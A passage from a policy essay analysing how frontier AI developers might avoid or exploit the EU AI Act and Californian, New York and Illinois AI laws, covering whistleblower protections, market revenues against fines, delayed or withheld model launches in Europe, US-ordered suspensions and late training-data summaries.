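| The company stopped training just below 10^26 operations to avoid a report | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| The company withheld a model from Europe to avoid the AI Act | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

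The whistleblower protections help against fraud but do almost nothing about lawful arbitrage. An engineer who reveals that the company deliberately stopped training a model below the threshold has no violation to report. Calling the model dangerous doesn't help, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, and a model below the threshold doesn't qualify as one.

New York may protect whistleblowers better without a special AI clause. According to the San Francisco Public Press, the state will rely on its existing law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That protection doesn't depend on training compute, so an engineer in New York could be protected when a colleague doing the same work under a Californian contract was not.

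A protected report also need not damage anyone's reputation. SB 53 protects covered employees who warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company about catastrophic danger. That list does not include the EU's AI Office, and the law does not explicitly protect disclosure to the public, even when danger is imminent. The bill text published by Sidley also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's Public Records Act. Customers, investors and potential recruits may therefore never learn of a report unless the attorney general acts on it, for example by suing.

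Even if OpenAI did fire Korbak over his communication with METR, SB 53 would probably not have helped him, because METR is a private nonprofit and not one of the recipients the law names. METR's own staff, as outside evaluators, have no protection under SB 53 either.

The remedies are also modest. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. An employee who sues may recover more, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that the law shifts the burden of proof to the employer. But *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, published by Tech Policy Press, predicts long and expensive litigation over who qualifies and what relief they can get. SB 53 protects salary and benefits but does not mention the loss of equity that Saunders described. For a long-serving researcher, that equity could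 be worth far more than a year's pay.

The duty to provide the anonymous channel depends on the same definitions that a developer might be trying to avoid. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, so on public information only one company certainly had to provide the channel. A developer that keeps every model below 10^26 operations never has to provide it, even if its staff know that it limited its training runs to avoid the law.

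## Premise four: the largest markets are too valuable to leave

A developer that leaves a jurisdiction loses every customer there, a far greater loss than the goodwill it risks by publishing a report late. A developer that instead keeps its models under a threshold does not lose those customers. The premise depends on how much developers earn in the regulated markets and on whether they have to leave those markets to escape the laws.

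### Moving the company but keeping the customers

In the EU and New York, the duties apply to developers that offer a model there, so relocating does little to avoid them. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore and kept its European customers would still owe the AI Office the same documents. Yew and colleagues note that some scholars read the EU AI Act's territorial provisions as an attempt to stop arbitrage by location. They expect companies to respond by trying to distance their models from the EU market on paper. The Act makes this harder because it also covers AI systems whose output people use in the EU.

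California's law is less clear. SB 53 mentions neither the developer's location nor its customers, so a company with no Californian office could argue that selling there doesn't bring it under the law. That argument would probably fail, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the US Supreme Court let California set conditions on pork sold in the state by farmers elsewhere. But a duty to publish a company-wide safety framework is less directly connected to a sale than a rule about the meat being sold, and no court has yet decided the question for SB 53. Illinois ties its disclosure statement to operating a frontier model in the state, but its audit clause has no such wording.

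Where a company is incorporated matters even less. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists it as a Delaware company with its head office in San Francisco, and SB 53's definition of a frontier developer depends on neither location.

A developer could still avoid one duty by moving staff. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees based in California, so a risk team moved to Texas would lose them. This would be regulatory arbitrage, and it might weaken the internal check on hidden evasion. But it would save almost no money, and the developer would have to persuade safety researchers to move.

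### What the markets are worth

Anthropic's figures are the best available because it has filed to go public. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment research profile that draws on the filing, puts revenue at $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $68 billion. Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports that about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. If that share hasn't changed, Anthropic's annual revenue is about $45 billion in the United States and $23 billion abroad.

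Neither figure gives a separate number for any of the four jurisdictions. For the states, a crude substitute is each one's share of the American economy. In 2024 that was about 14% for California, 8% for New York and 4% for Illinois, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The EU's share can't exceed the third of revenue earned abroad, and the table assumes it is a fifth of all revenue.

| Market | Basis | Rough yearly revenue for Anthropic |
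|---|---|---|
| California | 14% of US revenue | $6.3 billion |
| New York | 8% of US revenue | $3.6 billion |
| Illinois | 4% of US revenue | $1.8 billion |
| European Union | 20% of all revenue (assumed) | $13.6 billion |

The figure for California is probably too low, since many of the software companies that buy AI models are there. The figure for Europe could be too high, because the foreign third also includes the United Kingdom, Japan, India and other countries. The European market is growing quickly in any case. RTÉ reports an 11-fold increase in Anthropic's revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

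OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the quarter to September, equivalent to $40 billion a year, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI sees quarterly revenue rise by nearly 50% to $10bn*. By the end of the quarter, its annualised revenue was higher, at about $50 billion. This figure is derived from The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), which reports a $20 billion shortfall from the $70 billion a year that the company had indicated for September.

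OpenAI's European share of revenue can only be estimated from user numbers. Fortune (2025) reported that Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Spain together had 15% of ChatGPT's users. The Next Web's *ChatGPT Ads hits $1B annualised* reports that OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users under the EU's Digital Services Act. Neither figure converts easily into revenue. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that almost 90% of users live outside the United States and Canada, where internet companies tend to earn much less per user. Europeans presumably bring in more than the average user outside the United States and less than the average American, so a fifth of revenue is a reasonable guess for OpenAI too.

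### When leaving would pay

Suppose a developer earns yearly revenue R, of which a share s comes from one market. Let m be its margin, the fraction of revenue left after the costs that would disappear along with those customers. Leaving the market then costs it s × m × R a year in lost profit. Staying costs C, the expense of complying, plus p × F, the probability of a fine multiplied by its size. Leaving therefore pays only if

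C + p × F > s × m × R

A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, and a 40% profit margin would make $4 billion a year on its $10 billion of European revenue. The AI Act's maximum fine for breaching these duties, 3% of turnover, would be $1.5 billion. Even if the developer paid the maximum every year, it would be $2.5 billion a year better off staying in the EU, before the cost of compliance.

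That cost would have to be enormous to justify leaving the market. Yew and colleagues' figure of €400,000 is about one nine-thousandth of $4 billion. They also cite an estimate that the Act could add as much as 17% to development costs, which would be a large sum for a company that spends billions on training. But that estimate covers AI projects in general, and the cost of writing a safety report doesn't rise in proportion to the cost of a training run.

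Under this rule, a company does better to leave a market that is small enough, because the fine depends on worldwide turnover while the profit at stake comes only from that market. With a 40% margin, a fine of 3% of turnover that is certain to be imposed exceeds that profit if the market supplies less than 7.5% of revenue. A law modelled on the EU's would therefore be much riskier for a small country to adopt alone.

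TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) shows why net profit is the wrong margin to use, since by that measure OpenAI would have gained by leaving every market on earth. Most of those losses came from spending that would have continued without European customers, such as research on the next model. Sacra's *OpenAI* puts the company's gross margin, which excludes such spending, at 33%. For Anthropic, Sacra gives compute and infrastructure costs of $9.86 billion in the third quarter, which leaves 42% of revenue. Sacra warns that this isn't a gross margin, because some of the computing wasn't used to serve customers, but it is close enough for this purpose.

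The Act also bases the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover, which makes a large difference for a company growing this fast. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives Anthropic's full-year 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion, so the Commission could fine it at most about $140 million in 2026.

| | Illustrative developer | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $50 billion | $40 billion (third quarter × 4) | $68 billion (third quarter × 4) |
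| Margin | 40% | 33% | 42% |
| Yearly profit lost by leaving the EU, if it supplies a fifth of revenue | $4 billion | $2.6 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Maximum fine | $1.5 billion | $0.39 billion in 2026 | $0.14 billion in 2026 |
| EU share of revenue below which a certain maximum fine outweighs the profit | 7.5% | 3% | 0.5% |

Leaving looks even less attractive with the reported figures than with the invented ones. If only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue came from the EU, the profit lost by leaving would still be about twenty times the maximum fine. The gap will narrow when growth slows and the previous year's turnover is closer to the current year's.

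### What the simple rule leaves out

The best objection to this arithmetic is that a developer short of chips could offset some of the profit it loses by turning Europeans away, because it could use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere. Anthropic has been short of chips, and according to Sacra, it blamed the fall in its third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing. If the illustrative developer could replace three quarters of its lost European profit by serving customers elsewhere, leaving would cost it only $1 billion a year, less than the maximum fine.

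Even then, it would need to expect a more than two-thirds chance of that fine each year, and a developer that complied would have no reason to expect that. The shortage would also have to last. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, much of it for future computing capacity, and has to find customers for that capacity. A company with such commitments can't easily give up a market of 450 million people.

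Leaving is also hard to carry out. Eastmoney reports that about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distribution partners such as Amazon and Google. To leave the EU, Anthropic would have to stop those partners from selling its models to European cloud customers who still wanted them. Leaving a single American state would be even messier, because a bank that buys access for its whole staff will not want the product to stop working in its Chicago office.

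However, a company that leaves escapes all of a jurisdiction's laws at once, so the costs on the left side of the rule should also include those of privacy, competition and platform regulation. The maximum fine is 4% of turnover under the General Data Protection Regulation and 6% under the Digital Services Act. Together with the AI Act's 3%, the illustrative developer could in theory owe $6.5 billion in one year, well above the $4 billion it would lose by leaving. Nobody expects three maximum fines at once, let alone every year. But if a frontier developer ever did leave the EU, the transparency duties would probably be only a small part of the reason.

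### Staying and breaking the law

California's fines could hardly drive a developer out of the state. If the illustrative developer earned two thirds of its revenue in the United States, and California supplied 14% of its US revenue, leaving the state would cost it about $1.9 billion a year in profit. It would have to pay nearly 1,900 fines of $1 million every year before leaving made sense. Illinois is the smallest of the three state markets and will have the strictest duty, the yearly audit. On the same assumptions, leaving Illinois would cost the developer more than $500 million a year, which is more than any plausible audit of a company's paperwork would cost.

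The premise implies that developers will stay in the largest markets, but not that they will comply with the laws there. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

Suppose a company has a new model ready that will add 1% to its revenue, or $500 million a year. At a 40% margin, each day of sales brings in about $550,000 in profit. The transparency report needs another three weeks, so waiting for it would cost the company about $11.5 million. If the company launches now and publishes the report late, it risks a fine of at most $1 million, so breaking the law is cheaper even if the state is certain to catch the violation.

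A court could change this result by counting each late day as a separate violation, since 21 violations could cost $21 million. The Attorney General can also sue under other laws, as Bonta has done. A company preparing a report for the AI Office will already have written most of its California report. These are reasons to expect fair compliance in California, but none comes from the value of the market there.

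Disobeying the law is even cheaper in Illinois. The state bars large developers from operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty is $1,000 a day. A company could ignore the ban for a year for $365,000.

In the EU, the same three-week wait would cost the developer about $2.3 million in European profit. A 1% chance of the maximum fine has an expected cost of $15 million, so waiting is cheaper. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. The market's value then becomes a reason to obey, because a developer that breaks the rules might lose the revenue that kept it from leaving. The state laws contain no comparable power, so a developer can keep nearly all of its Californian profit while breaking Californian law.

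### Withholding one feature

Applying the rule to a single product leads to a different result. Suppose the illustrative developer has a feature that would raise its European revenue by 0.5%, or $50 million a year, and earn a profit of $20 million. Preparing it for European law would cost $5 million, and the company's lawyers estimate a 2% chance that it will bring the maximum fine of $1.5 billion. The expected fine is $30 million, so the total expected cost of releasing the feature is $35 million, which exceeds the $20 million profit. The company does better to withhold the feature and keep selling everything else.

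This happens because the maximum fine depends on the size of the company, not the size of the feature. Fining a percentage of worldwide turnover gives a large developer a strong reason to take the law seriously, but it also makes minor launches look not worth the risk. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so the fine for a small breach should be far below the maximum, though a cautious lawyer may not want to rely on that.

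Clearer guidance could change the company's decision even if the law stayed the same. If the lawyers put the risk at 0.5%, the expected fine drops to $7.5 million and the total cost to $12.5 million, so the company releases the feature. A flagship model that raised European revenue by 10% would earn $400 million a year, so withholding it would make sense only if the chance of the maximum fine were above about 26%. Delaying the small feature is also cheaper than cancelling it. A three-month delay costs only $5 million in profit, which may be worth it to learn how the Commission treats a competitor's version.

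How much a company loses also depends on whether its customers stay. Withholding a new product costs little if Europeans keep paying for the older one, but the company may lose the whole subscription if they switch to a rival. Google, Meta and Microsoft have less to lose than a developer that depends on its models for revenue, because most of their European revenue comes from advertising, software and cloud services that would continue anyway.

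A late launch in Europe may have nothing to do with the law, since companies often try a product at home first. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States and brought them to 31 European countries six months later, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026).

### Threats to leave

In May 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Reuters reported that he thought the draft over-regulated and expected lawmakers to soften it. Within days, he wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave.

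OpenAI appears to have expanded in the EU after the threat. The Currency's *What we know from OpenAI's first year doing business in Ireland* reports that OpenAI's Irish subsidiary began serving EU users directly on 15 February 2024, less than nine months later. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* says the company was the first American AI laboratory to sign the Code of Practice. In October 2026, two months after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI announced another 200 jobs in Dublin, bringing its planned Irish total to 450, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin* (2026). Anthropic is also adding 200 jobs in Ireland, and RTÉ lists legal and compliance among its hiring areas.

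Ireland also attracts technology companies for tax reasons, so these jobs don't prove that the AI Act is a light burden. They do show that the two companies expect to sell in Europe for years. Altman's threat may also have helped soften the draft, and the law he was warning about may never have come into force. In that case, his remark worked as a bargaining move but is still a poor guide to whether OpenAI would leave over the duties the EU actually adopted.

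The Californian case had a different cause. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed moving the company out of California as a last resort. They were worried about opposition to OpenAI's plan to restructure its for-profit business, not about SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed the same month. The state's attorney general was reviewing the plan, and charities and labour groups were campaigning against it. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave, and in October it promised to stay as part of its settlement with the attorney general.

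OpenAI's ability to raise money depended on the restructuring, so it mattered far more to the company than a transparency report does. If executives treated relocation as a last resort even then, they are unlikely to relocate to avoid publishing a document they already publish.

### What technology companies have withdrawn

Companies in other parts of the technology industry have carried out such threats, usually by withdrawing one feature. Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, required large platforms to pay publishers for news. Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August and was still blocking it two years later, but it kept the rest of its Canadian business.

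This fits the rule well. The Canadian government estimated that Meta would owe about C$62 million a year, while Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. By dropping news, Meta avoided the whole charge and lost little advertising. Google faced a larger bill but had more to lose, because its search engine would be worse without news. It agreed to pay C$100 million a year and kept its news links.

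The same pattern had appeared in Australia two years earlier. In January 2021, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country over a similar law, and Facebook threatened to remove news. Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. Facebook blocked news in February and restored it about a week later, when the government agreed to amend the law. Facebook could pressure the government by removing news without losing much business, whereas Google would have had to give up its main Australian business.

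Both news laws required large payments for a feature that Meta could do without, whereas the frontier AI laws require documents, most of which the leading developers write anyway. A developer also can't drop its best model as easily as Meta dropped news. So developers would probably be less willing to withhold a major model over transparency duties alone than the Canadian case suggests. That case is a better guide to what happens to minor features, or to products that also fall under a law that is more expensive to comply with.

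Google's retreat from mainland China in 2010 came closer to a full market exit. After a cyberattack it traced to China, the company refused to keep censoring its search results there and redirected its Chinese users to Hong Kong. Google earned only a small share of its revenue in China at the time, and censorship affected every search. Frontier developers earn a far larger share of their revenue in the EU, and its transparency rules don't restrict what their models may say.

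## Models delayed or withheld in the European Union

A developer loses far less by holding back one product than by leaving Europe, so if the transparency laws cause any visible arbitrage, it will most likely show up as late or missing launches in the EU. The best evidence on such launches comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit.

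### Eight years of releases

The researchers collected 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, from June 2018 to May 2026. They compared each model's availability in the EU and the UK with its availability in the United States. When a model arrived late or not at all, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases that came late or never | 11% | 7% |
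| Meta's releases that came late or never | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days, for the web app only | None |

The researchers found 68 delays and non-releases, and tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, the 68 cases appear to be the European and British totals added together. A model delayed or withheld in both markets would then count twice, so there could be as few as about 41 separate models.

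"Regulation" here mostly means data protection law, which in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The main difficulty was training on personal data, and difficulties were greater for models that handle images, audio or live video than for text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that any other law, including the AI Act, had delayed or blocked a release.

The UK is a useful comparison because it kept broadly the same data protection rules after leaving the EU but has no AI Act. Companies still delayed or withheld 7% of releases there, so the AI Act isn't needed to explain a large part of the European rate. The remaining four percentage points could in principle come from any law that only the EU has. GovAI attributes them to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how data protection law applies to language models.

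The timing also suggests that the AI Act did not cause the delays. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so they applied during the last ten months of the data. If they had led companies to hold models back, the rate of delayed or withheld models should have risen in those months. The rate had been falling for years, and among models publicly released between January and May 2026, the researchers found none that were delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK.

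Five months is a short period, though, and one company's releases tend to have the same outcome because the same lawyers handle them. Suppose the four companies released 30 models in that time, each with an 11% chance of a delay in the EU. If the releases were independent, the chance of seeing no delays would be about 3%, which would strongly suggest a real improvement. Since they are not, 30 releases without a delay would be much weaker evidence.

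More seriously, the study leaves out xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and all the Chinese developers. It also infers the causes of delays from public sources, and much of the public information about a delay is what the company chose to disclose. A company that was short of chips would probably rather blame EU regulation than itself, so 56 may be too high. It could also be too low, because a company that quietly shelved a European launch because of the AI Act would leave little public evidence.

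The data also stop in May 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should consider delayed access when designing AI rules.

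### Claude 3 Opus

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, and it became the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Developers in the EU could use it through the API as soon as Americans could, but Europeans had to wait 71 days to use it in Anthropic's web app.

This split makes the AI Act an unlikely cause. The Act's duties also cover a model offered only through a programming interface, so a developer trying to avoid them would have had to withhold the interface too. With a web app, the company itself collects conversations from large numbers of consumers, and data protection law applies directly to that collection.

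The dates fit this reading. The wait ended in May 2024, before the EU had formally adopted the AI Act and more than a year before the Act's duties for models took effect. Anthropic was also a young company with few staff in Europe, so it may have launched in stages partly for practical reasons.

The ten-week wait inconvenienced consumers but probably had little effect on European software companies, which had the model from the first day. Counting the launch as one delayed release obscures that difference.

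### Meta's multimodal Llama models

Meta's case is more serious because the company never released some of its models to European developers. In 2024 it decided not to launch its new Llama model in the EU. The model was multimodal, meaning it could handle images, audio and video as well as text. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, Meta's stated reason was the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

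That phrase doesn't name a law, but the dispute that preceded it was over the GDPR. In May 2024 Meta sent more than two billion notifications about its plan to train AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of Europeans who didn't fill in an objection form. According to CEPA, Ireland's Data Protection Commission said the plan violated the GDPR, and Meta had to pause it. Meta said at the time that its difficulty was with the GDPR, not the AI Act, and that it still planned to launch the model in Britain.

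Meta's choice of which models to release in Europe supports this explanation. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B there, a text model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Two months later it released the Llama 3.2 vision models, which process images and have up to 90 billion parameters, under terms that gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. A company worried about the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations should have been more reluctant to release the 405B model than the smaller vision models.

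The terms made an exception for Europeans using products that other companies had built on the vision models. A start-up in Berlin could not build an app on the models, but its customers could use one built by an American rival. Llama 4, which was also multimodal, came with the same exclusion in April 2025.

Meta withheld its vision models from the European Union outright. This fits the definition of regulatory arbitrage, since the company avoided a legal risk in one jurisdiction while its business elsewhere stayed the same. But the risk came from data protection law, so repealing the AI Act's transparency duties would not have led Meta to release the models there.

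CEPA reports that Google launched AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, in the United States in May 2024. Google planned to bring them to more than 100 countries but held them back in Europe. It had earlier postponed its chatbot Bard after the Irish regulator raised concerns. Apple also held back Apple Intelligence features and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that could require it to open those features to rival services and devices.

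The AI Act plausibly played a role in one of these cases, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode for ChatGPT. The feature might recognise emotions from speech, and the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. That ban restricts certain uses of AI and does not require developers to publish safety documents. OpenAI later launched the feature in Europe.

### Legal caution or political pressure?

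According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspect that American companies deliberately delay launches to undermine the rules, while the companies insist they are only being prudent. If the policymakers are right, the companies were withholding products as a form of lobbying, and the missing products are better evidence of the companies' political aims than of the burden of any particular law.

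The strongest evidence for the suspicion comes from Meta. In September 2024 it drafted an open letter signed by more than 50 companies, including Ericsson, Klarna and Spotify. The signatories warned EU policymakers that unless they modernised the GDPR, the rest of the world would build on technologies that Europeans would not have. Meta was already withholding one such technology, which made the warning more credible.

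Withholding Llama also lost Meta no European sales of the models, because people can download them for free. The restriction mainly affected European developers and companies, whose complaints are likely to reach politicians in Brussels. Meta had the highest rate of delays and non-releases of the four companies, which is consistent with companies withholding models more often when they have less to lose.

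Overall, the evidence for caution is still stronger. Regulators had already intervened against Meta and Google before those companies held products back, so the legal risk was real. Companies withheld less in Britain, where the law was similar but enforcement was softer. Most of the missing products later arrived without the EU repealing anything, and a company that withholds a product to force a change in the law has little reason to release it before the law changes.

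CEPA expected most companies to give in because the European market is too lucrative to ignore. Vera Jourová, the commissioner who led the EU's work on the GDPR, thought products might arrive one or two months later than elsewhere, or even half a year later, and found this acceptable if it made them better for people. Claude 3 Opus fits within that range, but Meta's vision models don't.

A company can have both motives. Its lawyers may advise against a launch for ordinary legal reasons, and its lobbyists may then use the missing product in their campaign. This is the most likely explanation for what Meta did. If so, clearer guidance would lead companies to release most of the products Europeans are missing, but it might not be enough where a company gives its model away and sees political value in withholding it.

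### After enforcement began

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. It was the first prominent launch that could show whether enforcement would keep a flagship model out of Europe.

OpenAI first released the model to a limited set of organisations. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promised it to all users of the main paid ChatGPT plans within days, and to developers through OpenAI's own interface and Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. The Lithuanian version of the announcement has the same terms and no exclusion for the EU. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a gradual launch that depended on the customer's subscription and product, with no separate schedule for Europe.

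European law did not require OpenAI to get approval before releasing a model. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Any delay would therefore have had to come from OpenAI's own preparation. The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is not a counterexample, because OpenAI cancelled it everywhere rather than only in the European Union.

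Europeans can also buy GPT-6.2 Astra, the November version. The vendor EUrouter lists it in *Microsoft Foundry (Sweden Central)* with all processing inside the EU. Some customers can't use a model that is on sale in the EU if the provider may process their data elsewhere. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Microsoft's cloud service did not guarantee EU processing for Claude, although Amazon's and Google's did. An IT architect in cancer care said his organisation used OpenAI's models on Microsoft's service because it needed guaranteed processing in the EU. Such gaps can keep a model from a hospital for months, and a count of launches would not include them.

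The clearest new case of withholding is Google's Gemini Tasks, a feature that lets users hand over jobs such as booking travel, making purchases and phoning businesses. In early December 2026, Google extended it beyond the original six countries to 184 more markets, but not to Europe. Simons (2026), in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, presumes privacy rules are the reason. Google gave no reason in its announcement, and a vice-president said the company hoped to enable the feature for Europe next.

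Privacy law is a reasonable guess for why Europeans can't use this feature, because it reads calendars and makes phone calls, which involves a lot of personal data, including data about people who never agreed to use it. A transparency duty would explain little, since Google offers Gemini itself in Europe and must provide the model's safety documents whether or not the feature is available there.

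Google also began rolling out Gemini 4 Live, a voice service, on 2 December. Kowalski (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Live Starts Rolling Out* that Google's glasses work only with accounts from the United States and South Korea. That restriction excludes most of the world, so there is no reason to blame EU law for it.

No European delay is publicly known for Gemini 4 itself, Claude Fable 5.2 or Meta's latest models. The lack of known delays is weaker evidence than OpenAI's launch announcement, particularly for Meta, because Meta withheld more than the other companies in the past and an unavailable free model may attract less attention than an unavailable subscription product.

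### Delays that began in Washington

Europeans lost access to two leading models in June 2026 because of an American order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that on 12 June the government told the company to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that day. Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not reliably exclude only foreign nationals.

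The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and objected that the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company restored global access to Fable 5 on 1 July. The interruption lasted 19 days.

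OpenAI had similar trouble releasing GPT-5.6 that month, when two White House offices asked it to limit the release while the government built a system for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. About 20 government-approved companies got early access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and the release was confined to the United States.

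Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI then scheduled the wider launch for 9 July. Europeans and nearly everyone in the United States had waited about two weeks.

Developers also restrict some models to selected organisations because the models could help attackers as well as defenders. GovAI counts GPT 5.5 Cyber, GPT Rosalind and Claude Mythos among these trusted-access releases. According to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after the first partners. That delay may matter more than a consumer's wait for a chatbot, because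 it gave an agency that helps defend European networks less time to prepare for what such models can do.

| Product | Wait in the EU | Could the American public use it meanwhile? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus web app, 2024 | 71 days | Yes | Probably data protection law |
| Llama 3.2 vision models, 2024 | Not licensed to people or companies in the EU | Yes | Data protection law, by Meta's account |
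| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 19 days without access | No | US order |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | About two weeks | No | US request |
| Mythos 5 for ENISA, 2026 | Three months after the first partners | No | Restricted access |
| Gemini Tasks, December 2026 | Continuing | Yes | Presumably privacy law |

GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access to AI models than regulation. The events of 2026 support this conclusion for the most capable models. Any count of late European launches that includes those models will greatly exaggerate the effect of European law.

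Restricted programmes could still make arbitrage harder to detect. A developer that offers a model only to selected partners can choose partners outside Europe for the first six months, which would keep the model off the EU market and probably outside the Act's duties during that time. If the developer cited the risk of misuse, outsiders would have trouble telling whether its actual reason was to delay its filings to the AI Office. No developer is known to have done this.

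### Late disclosure instead of late launches

None of these delays is known to have resulted from a duty to document, test or report on a model. This finding is fairly well supported for the period up to May 2026, when the duties applied but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. For the four months since August, the evidence comes from a few launches, and GPT-6 Astra is the most informative of them.

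Companies have responded differently to the AI Act's duty to publish a summary of training content. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, the European think tank Open Future criticised providers for failing to publish summaries after the duty took effect. It suggested that they were delaying until enforcement began, each waiting for another to publish the first complete summary.

About one in three public summaries of training data were still missing when enforcement began, according to *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. The published summaries often lacked detail. Most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which version they had used, and none listed the websites they had crawled themselves, although the official template asks for them.

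So providers have responded to this duty by disclosing late or disclosing little, while they keep selling their models. This is non-compliance in some cases and minimal compliance in others, and neither requires a company to rearrange its business. It is a problem for anyone who wants to know what is in the training data, but it does not support the fear that transparency rules will deprive Europeans of models.

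Smaller developers seem to pay the Act even less attention. Mojica-Hanke (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than five million records on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and found just over 1,500 that explicitly mention the Act, or about 0.03%. In the model and dataset descriptions that mention it, developers mostly claim to comply or make users responsible for compliance. Some say the Act doesn't apply because their model is not general-purpose. That is probably true of many small models, but a developer exploiting the definition to avoid the Act would write the same thing.

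The argument that companies will withhold models is stronger for duties that would change what they do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), on British AI policy, warns that companies may leave the UK market if the UK imposes requirements they don't already meet. The leading developers mostly already meet requirements for safety frameworks and system cards. The training summary requires them to do something new, yet companies have kept selling in the EU, a larger market than Britain and harder to give up.

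A transparency duty could still indirectly lead a company to withhold a model, by exposing the company to liability under other laws. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments to train Claude. A summary listing every crawled website would give such plaintiffs useful evidence, and data protection authorities could also use it. If a company then withheld a model from Europe, it would probably blame copyright or privacy law, and researchers working from public sources would classify the case under those laws.

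So far, omitting the websites from the summary has cost companies much less than withholding the model from Europe. That could change if the Commission starts rejecting summaries that lack detail and fining the companies that publish them.

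## Lobbying to change the rules

A company that persuades lawmakers to drop a duty avoids it without risking a fine, leaving a market or redesigning a model. Lobbying is evidence of which duties companies most want to escape, although it isn't itself regulatory arbitrage. Some of the amendments that followed lobbying have also made the laws easier to avoid.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. A developer that relocates, abandons a market or withholds a model is using exit, and one that lobbies is using voice. Definitional avoidance fits neither category well, since the developer stays in the market without pressing for change.

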